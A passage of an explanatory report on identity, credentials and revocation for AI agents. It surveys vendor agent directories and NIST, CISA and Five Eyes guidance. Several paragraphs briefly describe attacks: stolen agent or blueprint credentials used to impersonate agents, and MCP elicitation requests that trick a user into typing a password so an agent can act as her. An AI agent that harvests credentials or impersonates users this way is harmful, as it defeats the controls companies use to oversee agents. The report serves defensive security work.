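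The framework sets no deadline for ending access. It specifies how to deliver an event, but the receiver decides how to respond and may do nothing. The company's login system and the assistant's vendor must both support the framework, and many vendors do not. The events describe users, sessions, credentials and devices, so a company that wants to report a misbehaving agent must do so in those terms, for example by revoking the session in which the agent works.

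Even an instant signal helps only after someone has noticed a problem. Salesloft and Salesforce took 12 days to revoke Drift's stolen tokens, so revoking them 45 minutes sooner would have changed little. Faster signals help most when software detects the theft and sends the signal automatically.

### Directories for agents

Companies have long kept directories of employees and applications, and identity vendors now add agents to them.

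Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own identity, which a developer creates from a template called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for the agents made from it. Each agent can have a sponsor, a person who is responsible for it and decides whether it is still needed. An administrator can disable one agent, or disable the blueprint to stop all the agents that depend on it. But someone who steals a blueprint's credentials could act as any of those agents.

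Okta lets a company register agents alongside its employees and assign each agent a human owner. Okta's Universal Logout can end a user's sessions and revoke tokens at applications that support it. Cross App Access lets the company centrally withdraw an assistant's permission to use an application.

Amazon's AgentCore Identity combines a directory with a credential broker. It stores each outside token under a specific agent and user, so an agent working for Ana shouldn't receive a colleague's token.

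An agent with its own identity can still have broad access, as Unit 42's findings on Google's Vertex AI showed. These directories are most complete for agents that a company builds or registers itself. An outside assistant that Ana connects may appear only as an ordinary application, and an agent in her browser may not appear at all. Aembit, which manages credentials for software, has offered a product for such agents since October 6, 2026. According to Agent Security Index, it gives an employee's personal agent an identity tied to the employee, with short-lived credentials that the company can revoke separately. The index lists 16 such products, 14 of them commercial. Its lab assessments of the Aembit and BeyondTrust products are pending.

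### What official bodies ask for

NIST has done the most detailed official work on agents' identities. A February 2026 draft paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds and documents example systems using commercial products. The paper consists largely of questions, including how a company should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and whether an agent's identity should last for one task or permanently. Other questions are how to give an agent only the privileges it needs when nobody can predict all its actions, and whether a user may see the combined result when an agent draws on several sources.

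The project would cover agents inside companies, where an employer has more control over the agents and the systems they use. One proposed example is an assistant that manages calendars and drafts documents, similar to Ana's. Booth and colleagues leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, at least initially, so the first project would not help a train company decide whether to admit an unknown agent to its website.

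The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November 10 conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In an August post that draws on these responses, NIST argues that companies should treat agents as separate parties, with their own identifiers and credentials tied to the person or system operating them. NIST also warns that shared credentials, permanent keys, broad permissions and too many approval requests would bring back problems that identity specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate.

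The post also describes a risk that arises even when an agent has its own identity. MCP has a feature called elicitation, through which Ana could receive a request for more information during a task. If the request is for her password and she types it in, the agent can impersonate her. MCP's rules warn against using the feature for sensitive information.

NIST's advice relies on standards companies can already use, including OAuth, SPIFFE and DPoP. Several commenters on the post thought this did not go far enough, because an agent can change tools or delegate work after it receives permission. One wrote that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. The objection is fair, but restricting access still limits the damage an agent can do when its behavior can't be controlled.

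The NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.) The NCCoE accepts feedback with no deadline. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued NIST's series of posts in October. In November, Galluzzo still described the demonstration as planned, so companies do not yet have a tested example to copy.

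Another part of NIST asked more broadly how to secure agents, and Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarized the answers in May in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most common requests in those filings. Respondents wanted agent identities, narrow credentials, a layer of fixed rules outside the model, and existing security guidance adapted to agents. They also asked for monitoring that can undo an agent's actions, which revocation alone cannot do.

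Some respondents worried about too much regulation as well as too little. OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* asks for guidance that points to practical standards and avoids prescriptive mandates, because teams cut corners when requirements are too burdensome. The foundation develops some of those standards, so it has an interest in their adoption, but its argument matches NIST's concern about making secure methods easy to use.

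NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, have also finished more general guidelines on protecting tokens, and NIST (2026) announced the final version on September 15. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud providers issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those for single sign-on and for programs. They apply to people's logins as well as to agents, and are more developed than NIST's work on agents alone.

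The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) have also published joint guidance, which warns of attackers who impersonate agents or steal their credentials to work inside trusted processes, according to Entrust's *Agentic AI Reference Architecture*. Entrust, which sells identity products, uses the warning to support its recommendation to verify an agent's human owner with methods such as biometrics. That could help establish who is responsible for an agent, but it would not stop an attacker from stealing a token the agent already holds.

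In August 2026, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the federal government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

None of this guidance binds a private company by itself. Booth and colleagues' paper is a draft that asks for comments, and the NCCoE's eventual guide would offer an example for companies to adapt. The token guidelines and the joint guidance are recommendations. A contract or a regulator can make such recommendations compulsory for a particular company, for example as a condition of selling cloud services to a government. General laws also apply. For example, a company subject to the EU's data protection law has to protect the personal data in Ana's mailbox whether she or her assistant reads it.
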